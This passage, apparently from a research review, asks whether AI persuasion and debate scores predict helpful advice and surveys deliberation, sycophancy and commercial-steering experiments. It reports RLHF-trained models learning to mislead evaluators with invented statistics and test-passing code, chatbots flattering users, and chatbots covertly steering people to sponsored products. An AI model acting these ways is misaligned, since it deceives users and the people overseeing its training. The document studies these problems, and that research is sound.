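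Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference, although they didn't test this. This is plausible because the model in the donation experiment usually endorsed what people already planned to do. The format may also matter, since participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people with other views, while chatbot users decide what to ask.

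### The Habermas Machine

AI has brought people's opinions closer together when it worked with a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024).

In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predicted rankings in a simulated election to pick a winner. The members then rated and ranked several such winners, wrote criticisms of their favourite, and received revised versions.

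Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so this doesn't show that the system could beat professionals. The effect on opinion is more relevant here. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points after mediation, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, the effect was similar in an exploratory analysis of cases where a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may bring people together whoever writes the statements.

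Tessler and colleagues repeated their main results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. However, the assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include, and the AI system doesn't check facts. The researchers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement. Agreement reached this way is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than the results of a deliberative poll.

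Some of the agreement came from people joining the majority. In rounds where the group started divided, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority grew 20–26% of the time. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total and had a 29% weight in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average, so the minority in a particular group isn't guaranteed any influence. Ordinary chatbots may do worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models systematically under-represent minority views.

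Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise endorsement may hinder people from working out their own views. The original paper anticipates part of this objection, saying that a statement can describe several opinions and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair, even if they still disagree. The objection still has some force because the system chooses statements by predicted approval, which makes it similar to a chatbot trained on user ratings.

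Later work has mostly looked at how to use such a system with many more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss whether it could ease the usual trade-off among wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but people might learn little from a discussion they didn't join.

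A field trial in the London borough of Camden used different technology for a similar purpose. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter to them in social care, and 41 of them then discussed the subject in three online sessions. Their feedback was very positive, though several would have liked to see one another during the audio-only parts. This feedback describes their experience of taking part and doesn't show whether the technology improved anyone's judgement.

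### The right direction for the wrong reasons

A model could give people bad arguments, or only one side, and still move their opinions the same way a deliberative poll does. The DeliberationBench experiment didn't check the models' claims or test what participants had learned. This is a realistic concern because the most persuasive models in the levers study were also among the less accurate.

The benchmark's creators, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, accept this point. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* says that a perfect correlation isn't the goal, but that a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, is a reason for concern. It recommends using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people believing true things and represents different views fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a warning system, but it also means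 that a good result is fairly weak evidence of how well people reasoned.

They also warn developers not to train models to score well on it. Because the poll results are known, a developer could reward a model for pushing users toward them with whatever arguments worked. The score would then be an ordinary persuasion score, with the poll results as the assigned positions.

A mismatch isn't always bad either, because a model might give people important information that participants in a 2019 poll didn't have. The researchers left out some subjects, including immigration, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the polls. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, particularly where the shift would benefit the company that made the model. Such a shift could easily occur on the chatbot proposals, some of which concern whether chatbots should use people's past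 conversations or online activity.

Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so the team plans to use simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation shows something unusual. They intend to check the simulation against human data first. This check is necessary because simulated people have responded quite differently from real ones in several of the studies described earlier, and if the simulation missed a problem, the team would not run the experiment that could have found it.

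In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measure whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom by comparing the order of participants' answers before and after. If everyone's support rises by one point, the average changes but the order doesn't, which looks more like a shared influence than like individuals weighing the arguments for themselves. The same calculation would work for conversations with AI.

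Researchers can also score the conversation itself. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicEval, which grades a chatbot on whether it is even-handed, challenges the user's reasoning and avoids flattery. The team is still testing whether a chatbot that does well on these criteria helps voters.

Revel (2026) measured the effect on people's reasoning more directly in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them toward a position. Their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups that hadn't reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected without AI. The 0.31 difference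 means that a randomly chosen group from the AI condition would outscore one that hadn't reflected about 59% of the time. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed, and seemed to come from better-justified arguments, more effort to find agreement and more respect for counterarguments. A persuasion test could not have measured this benefit, because the chatbot wasn't arguing for a position.

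## What happens when nobody checks the outcome

In most of the trials described so far, researchers checked the outcomes. They knew the right diagnosis, or went back to participants weeks later to ask how they were. People taking advice in ordinary life often can't check. The results of a pension choice may not be clear for thirty years. The effects of advice about a marriage are private, so the company that made the chatbot never learns of them. And someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice won't find out how the old job would have turned out.

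When nobody checks whether advice worked, people choose and train AI systems at least partly by how convincing their advice is. Users return to the chatbot that seemed most sensible, companies buy the model that impressed them in a demonstration, and developers train models on ratings that people give soon after reading an answer. Whether this leads to worse advice depends on how strongly convincingness and accuracy are correlated among the available systems.

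### Picking the most convincing of ten

Suppose a buyer compares ten models and picks the one with the highest persuasion score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Let r be the correlation between persuasion and accuracy across models. If the relationship is linear, a model one standard deviation above average in persuasion is, on average, r standard deviations above average in accuracy. Compared with picking a model at random, then,

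expected change in accuracy = r × 1.54 × standard deviation of accuracy

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a correlation of 0.2 gains the buyer 1.5 points and a correlation of −0.3 loses 2.3. With more models to choose from, the winner is more extreme and the effect is larger:

| Correlation (r) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
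| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| 1 (choosing by accuracy itself) | +2.8 | +7.7 | +12.5 |

The value of r probably depends on which models are on the list. The political experiments described earlier suggest it could be positive across models of very different sizes but negative among similar models that differ mainly in post-training.

Users also follow a convincing adviser more often, which the table leaves out. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time alone, can't tell good advice from bad, and switches in half of disagreements. With an average adviser, who is right 70% of the time, the accuracy formula gives 65%. If r is −0.3 and the user picks the most convincing of ten advisers, the adviser's expected accuracy falls to 67.7%. But if the user then switches in 70% of disagreements, final accuracy still rises slightly, to 65.4%.

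This works only because the adviser is still much more accurate than the user. If the average adviser is right 62% of the time, the same choice lowers the user's accuracy from 61% to 59.8%, slightly below what they would score alone. Choosing by persuasiveness is therefore riskiest on questions where models are barely better than the people asking, and those questions are hard to identify when nobody checks outcomes.

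### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem in other markets. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example. A driver whose car runs well after a £600 repair doesn't know whether a £50 repair would have been enough. A mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and fixes it can sell unnecessary work, do too little, or charge for work they never did.

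Sellers in such markets don't always cheat their customers. In theory, they have less room to do so if customers can verify what work was done, if the law makes sellers pay for repairs that fail, if the diagnosis comes from someone who doesn't sell repairs, or if second opinions are cheap.

Unlike the mechanic, an AI company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from recommending one career over another. It does earn more if users keep coming back, which could favour advice that people enjoy hearing. If the company also sells sponsored recommendations, it has the mechanic's incentive to recommend what earns it more.

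Chatbots are also much easier to inspect than mechanics, because an auditor can put a thousand questions with known answers to the same model that customers use. But this only works for questions whose answers can be checked, and good results on those may be weak evidence of how well the model gives career advice.

### Training on approval

Model training provides the clearest evidence that choosing advisers by approval can produce misleading ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are correct.

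*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answer. The other wrote programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, or ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for judging correctly.

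| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted is close to p_w in the accuracy formula, the rate at which users adopt wrong advice, so training for approval made the models more dangerous to rely on. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than random guessing.

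The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models', so they weren't being lazy. The trained question-answering model was better at inventing statistics, picking out favourable quotations and keeping its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought to try. In one example, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests.

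When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem. The models are old and small, and the reward for programming was only a stand-in for human approval, so the figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Developers can also now reward code for passing a full set of tests. But rewarding correctness requires known correct answers, which most personal advice lacks.

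In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues, described earlier, a model trained on a weaker model's approval also became less accurate as its reward rose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects the same kind of training to flattery. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after simulating an answer's consequences, instead of relying on immediate approval. This could help with decisions whose results take a long time to appear, such as those about pensions, if the simulation is realistic.

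Preference training does not always make a model much more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions. The first stage used web pages promoting conspiracy theories, mainly to stop the model from refusing requests. Further training on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer whichever of two arguments had changed more minds, added only 0.03.

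With about 175 people in each group, that last stage could still have added as much as 0.2. It also reused the data from the previous stage, so there may have been little left to learn. In the levers study, choosing replies with a reward model did make models more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their result shows only that developers can train a small model to persuade by giving it good examples. A higher score from such training would not be a reason to expect better advice.

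### Flattery

An adviser can also win approval by taking the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 models do this. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of the posts.

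They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of these, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the difference between people who got the flattering reply and those who got the critical one, on seven-point scales:

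| | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also liked the flattering chatbot more. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, participants rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical chatbot. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings or repeat visits would choose the flattering one.

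However, in the experiment about people's own conflicts, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and a balanced adviser might have left people somewhere in between. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. It was clearer who was in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but no real relationships were at stake.

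A typical persuasion benchmark would probably miss flattery, because a flatterer makes people surer of their existing opinions instead of changing them. Rankings based on user votes are more vulnerable, since they would directly reward the extra approval that flattery earns.

### Hidden interests

A model may also serve someone other than the person it advises. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five frontier models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books that came up as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the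 share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

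If the persuasion made hardly anyone switch away from a sponsored book, the third chatbot steered about 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to a sponsored one ((61.2 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8)). The chatbot in the fund experiment happened to turn the same share of right choices into wrong ones.

But the readers weren't clearly worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as suitable as the others that came up. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it didn't differ detectably between groups. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower. This experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices without most people noticing, and the fund experiment shows that similar influence can lead people to a worse product. Both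 may overstate how easily this would happen outside a study, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and people probably take more care over expensive purchases.

The persuading chatbots rarely lied. Fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of unsponsored ones. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. A claim-by-claim fact-check would mostly miss these tactics, as it would the paltering described earlier.

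When told to persuade, the five models didn't differ detectably in how well they steered people. Without that instruction, the same models had almost no influence. A persuasion leaderboard wouldn't have helped anyone choose between these shopping assistants, because it doesn't cover what the shop has told its chatbot to do.

Commercial interests can also reach users through the sources a chatbot relies on. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics. The researchers examined the answers and didn't follow any patients.

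### A conversational manner

An adviser's manner can make the same advice more believable. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 adults who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant. The assistant followed a script that contained false claims. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of these claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants got a chatty version of the assistant and others a plainer one.

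People who used the chatty version of the chatbot found the false information about ginger more credible. The chattiness seems to have weakened their assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. According to the Russian newspaper Vek (2026), this version greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its answers as if typing them. These features aren't evidence about ginger, so any approval a chatbot gains from them is unrelated to the quality of its advice.

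In the flattery experiments, by contrast, a warm tone had no detectable effect on how people judged their own behaviour. Tone may matter more when people are deciding whether to believe a fact than when they are hearing their own behaviour judged. The health experiment measured belief straight after a scripted chat, so we don't know whether participants would have acted on that belief.

People usually treat confidence as a clue to how much an adviser knows. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the medical researcher Mahmud Omar says that an unsure doctor will hesitate or order another test, whereas a language model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. If so, patients lose a signal they rely on with doctors.

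### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most persuasion tests tell the model to persuade, so their scores might have little to do with ordinary conversations. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday exchanges. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit posts that discussed mental health, politics or marketing, or asked for simple explanations. They gave the models only minimal instructions in some conversations and, for comparison, told them to be persuasive in the rest.

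Researchers checked 7,657 model replies for unrequested persuasion and found at least one of 40 listed techniques in all but three. They found at least one in 63.4% of popular human replies to the same posts. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% for people. People appealed more to negative emotion and used more personal testimony. The models used encouragement in 53.1% of their replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

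These numbers are less alarming than they seem. The audit counts giving a reason as a logical appeal, and a good adviser is supposed to give reasons. The models' replies were also more structured and contained more information than the human ones, so they had more chances to include at least one technique. Another model counted the techniques and the users were simulated, so the audit can't show that anybody changed their mind. These techniques may be as poor a guide to actual persuasion as the manipulative cues Akbulut and colleagues counted.

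The audit suggests that persuading and advising are less distinct than the tests imply. A model's skill at arguing may affect users even when nobody has assigned it a position to promote.

### From changed minds to lasting harm

These studies differ a good deal in how close they come to showing that somebody was worse off:

| Route | Demonstrated in experiments | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | People accepted more wrong answers from small models | Current chatbots give worse advice because of it |
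| Flattery | People felt surer of themselves and less willing to make amends | Damaged relationships and growing dependence on AI |
| Hidden interests | More people chose sponsored books and, in the fund experiment, a worse investment | Large losses in ordinary shopping and saving |
| Conversational manner | False health claims became more credible | People fall ill or delay treatment |
| Unrequested persuasion | Models used persuasive techniques in simulated chats | Any effect on real users |

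The larger worry is that these effects reinforce one another. Users would return to the advisers that please them, developers would train on those preferences, and the next models would be more pleasing but no more accurate. Cheng and colleagues warn of such a loop. There is reasonably good evidence that people prefer flattery and that training on approval can produce misleading answers. But the studies tested these effects separately, on different models, and none followed the loop through several generations of a real product.

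There is also some evidence that companies don't simply follow user approval. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o after a public backlash over how sycophantic it was. Users evidently can object to blatant flattery, but they are less likely to object to a milder version that seems like fair advice, as it apparently did to many participants in the experiments.

### Safeguards for unchecked advice

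In the health experiment, a button for checking the assistant's facts lowered trust only among people who pressed it. Some participants could choose whether to press it, some had to, and others saw only a warning or nothing. When pressing it was optional, 61 of 122 people did so, according to Vek. The results from the required check are better evidence, because people who choose to check may already have been doubtful. But the assistant's information was always false in this part of the test, so lower trust was always the right response. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button would help people tell good advice from bad or just make them warier of everything.

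Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that cues to verify an AI search engine's answer did not make people more likely to check it. People checked more when they were sceptical, and less when the answer cited highly credible sources. A conversational manner that reduces scepticism could therefore make people less likely to check when they most need to.

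Disclosing an adviser's motive had no clear effect in two tests. The "Sponsored" labels and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. In the fund experiment, telling people about the bank's interest made no difference. Someone who knows that an adviser has a motive still doesn't know which parts of its advice to discount.

Instructions to use only accurate arguments worked much better, at least in experiments on conspiracy theories, where they removed most of a model's ability to promote one. They should help most against invented evidence. They would help less where there may be no false statement to remove, such as when a shopping assistant describes rival products truthfully but without enthusiasm, or a chatbot tells someone they were right to skip a friend's wedding.

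Repeated use can protect people if they find out which answers were wrong, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People can get that feedback within seconds on a quiz, but not on advice about a career or a pension. Repeatedly using an adviser for such decisions may therefore make them more familiar with it without showing them much about how good its past advice was.

People can consult a second adviser without waiting for results, and a capable critic helped in some of the debate experiments. Asking another chatbot is easy, but the two may share weaknesses. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested tended to side with users, so a second chatbot may also take the user's side in a quarrel. Live Science reports that in Omar's study, 20 models failed to reject false medical claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual and 46% when it sounded clinical. A model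 asked to check another's clinical-sounding advice might miss the same mistakes.

Professional liability gives human advisers a reason to be careful even when clients can't judge their work. A client who sues usually has to show that the advice caused a loss, which is difficult when results are late or have many causes. But professional bodies can discipline an adviser for how they gave the advice, such as failing to ask about the client's circumstances or hiding a commission, without waiting to see how the client fares. Chatbots could also be checked without waiting for outcomes. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions companies give their models, and rules that keep recommendations separate from commercial aims. In their experiment, most people who used the chatbots that steered them didn't know it was happening, but an auditor who read the instructions would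 have known immediately.

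## How to test a score against the results of advice

An auditor can find a hidden motive by reading a chatbot's instructions, but can't tell from them whether its advice helps people. A direct test would randomly assign people to advice from different models, then correlate the models' persuasion or debate scores with how well those people do. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest studies compare people's results across several models but don't have a separate persuasion score for each model.

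### The nearest studies

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, come closest. Their 162 participants, who all reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Net benefit is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong:

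| Model | Model's own accuracy | Answers changed | Net benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 30.0% | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 31.2% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 28.4% | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 25.3% | 12.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0% | 30.9% | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 18.0% | 8.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | 50.6% | 19.0% | 7.0 |

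Across the eight models, net benefit correlates at 0.80 with the share of answers changed and at 0.91 with the model's own accuracy. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (about 0.2 to 0.96 for the share changed and about 0.55 to 0.98 for accuracy), so we can't tell from the table which is the better predictor. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5's net benefit was more than twice that of the SFT version of Tülu 3, although the two changed almost the same share of answers.

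The 0.80 probably overstates what a persuasion score could predict. Both numbers come from the same trials, so every helpful change of answer raises both. Only 45.7% of participants' first answers were right, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to change for the worse. The models also wrote analyses of the question, whereas most persuasion tests would have them argue for an assigned answer.

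*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used a design close to what a direct test needs. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did work tasks with one of 13 randomly assigned models or with no AI, and experts graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it, while the best models working alone scored above 6. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was strong or weak, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

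Giving persuasion tests to those 13 models would complete a small version of the direct test. The results might not show much, because no score can predict which model people do best with if they do about equally well with all of them. How much the choice of model matters seems to depend on the task. In an earlier paper of the same title, Merali (2024) gave 300 translators one of 13 models or none, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model.

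Even a model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well people do when they have to converse with it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared models answering questions alone with people answering the same questions with a model's help. The models' accuracy did not predict the users' accuracy in maths, physics or moral reasoning. The medically trained participants read finished analyses of the full question, which may be why the models' accuracy predicted their results better.

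### What the direct test would involve

The persuasion scores and the advice results should come from different conversations, so that no change of mind counts toward both. In the persuasion conversations, models would argue for assigned positions, as usual. In the advice conversations, they would choose their own recommendations under ordinary instructions. Poungpeth and colleagues found that models use persuasive techniques in nearly every conversation without being told to, so a third score would also be useful, measuring how much each model changes people's views when nobody has asked it to.

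Neither the participants nor the people grading the results should know which model each participant has. Researchers should also test the product people actually use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that identical prompts produced different benchmark results in public chatbots than in the programming interfaces researchers normally use.

Researchers need a control group without advice to tell whether the best adviser helped people or only harmed them least. They don't need one to calculate the correlation, because subtracting the same baseline from every model's result leaves the correlation unchanged. Another group using its usual sources, as in the medical-decision trial, would show whether the AI is better than those sources.

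The researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any data. Otherwise, with twenty possible outcomes, one will probably correlate with the persuasion scores by chance. For a question with a known answer, the outcome can be the final decision. For advice about money or health, it should include what people did and how they fared some months later. The researchers should then also report how many people in each group did not complete the follow-up.

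Researchers should record refusals separately in both halves of the test. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend also reporting indirect refusals, such as correcting a claim instead of defending it, and the exact instructions given to the model. The researchers could then calculate the correlation twice, once with refusals scored as zero and once without them.

### How many models and how many people

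The sample size for the correlation is the number of models, however many people take part. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a relationship that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is about 29. For 0.3, n is about 85. A study of 13 models could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.71 or more, and a study of eight only those above about 0.85. (Rank correlations need slightly more models than this.)

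Noise in either measure lowers the observed correlation, so more models are needed to detect it. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the persuasion test has a reliability of 0.9, and the measure of usefulness has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.40. Detecting a correlation of 0.40 takes about 46 models, compared with about 19 for a correlation of 0.6.

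More participants per model would raise the reliability. Dementaviciute and colleagues planned their own samples with a formula that works here too:

reliability = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w² / n)

Here s_b is the standard deviation between models, s_w is the standard deviation between people who use the same model, and n is now the number of people per model. Suppose we measure how accurately people decide, and s_b is 5 percentage points and s_w is 20. Sixteen people per model would give a reliability of 0.5, and 144 would give 0.9. With 29 models, reaching 0.9 would take about 4,200 people, roughly the size of the DeliberationBench experiment. If s_b were only 2 points, reaching 0.9 would take 900 people per model, or about 26,000 in total.

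Testing only the leading models would also shrink the correlation. If k is the spread of persuasion scores among the tested models divided by the spread among all models, then a correlation of r across all models becomes

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35, which would take about 61 models to detect. Reliability would also fall, because the real differences between models get smaller while the noise stays the same. There are very few leading models at any one time, so a study limited to them would probably miss even a fairly strong relationship.

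### Removing general capability

A wide range of models brings back the problem of general capability, which could raise both scores without either affecting the other. Researchers can calculate what is left once they remove the part of each score that general capability predicts. If p is the persuasion score, u is usefulness and c is capability, the partial correlation is

(r_pu − r_pc × r_uc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_uc²))

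Suppose persuasion and usefulness correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.7. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between persuasion and usefulness is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so the persuasion score adds almost nothing to an exam score in predicting usefulness. If each correlates with capability at only 0.4, the partial correlation is about 0.40, and the persuasion score would be worth adding.

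Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide a procedure for checking what a score measures. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then correlated the model rankings from every remaining pair. This let them check whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly (convergent validity) and whether rankings correlate less across different concepts (discriminant validity).

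Many benchmarks failed one of these checks. Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests agreed with each other about as well as tests within each group did. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

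The same procedure could compare persuasion, debate, capability and advice tests on one set of models. If a persuasion test ranked models more like a capability test than like the advice tests, a buyer could just use the capability test. Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability from their correlations. To remove it, they suggest finding the first principal component, which is roughly the single scale that best summarises all the benchmarks, and subtracting the part of each benchmark's scores that it predicts.

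They found that benchmarks tended to rank models similarly when both used an LLM judge, and that this predicted agreement much better than whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. If an LLM judge scored both a model's persuasiveness and the quality of its advice, the two scores might agree because of the judge's preferences. The measure of usefulness therefore has to come from people's decisions or from later events.

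Even a partial correlation wouldn't show that persuasiveness makes advice more useful, since something other than capability might raise both. An experiment could test whether it does by changing only the wording of the advice and keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Cheng, Chan and colleagues tried something similar with simulated decision-makers and found that wording alone could lead them away from the choice the information supported. The next step would be to repeat this with people.

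### Measures closer to usefulness

Until someone runs the direct test, evaluators can use measures that depend less on winning. One is the gap between a model's power to argue for true answers and its power to argue for false ones. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, define it as

gap = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the right answer after hearing the model argue for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing the model argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is 0.29. This sounds favourable to the truth, but a judge who started at 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one already had a gap of 0.41. The model moved the judge by 20 points either way and reduced the relative advantage of being right.

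Sudhir and colleagues designed this measure to compare debate with other set-ups, and tried it on 100 school maths questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate produced the largest gap. When the judge questioned a single advocate, the gap was smaller than with no help. If applied to individual models, the measure would leave out how often each one chooses the right side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on more than 90% of a sample of these questions. A model that is nearly always right can be useful even if it would also argue well for a wrong answer.

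Discernment can also be positive when advice doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a user who is right 60% of the time alone adopts 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, for a discernment of 50 points. If the adviser is right only 30% of the time, the accuracy formula gives a gain of zero. Discernment also depends on how willing people are to take any advice, so Berger and colleagues measure this willingness separately from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In their model, greater willingness to follow the AI helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and it helps more when the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.

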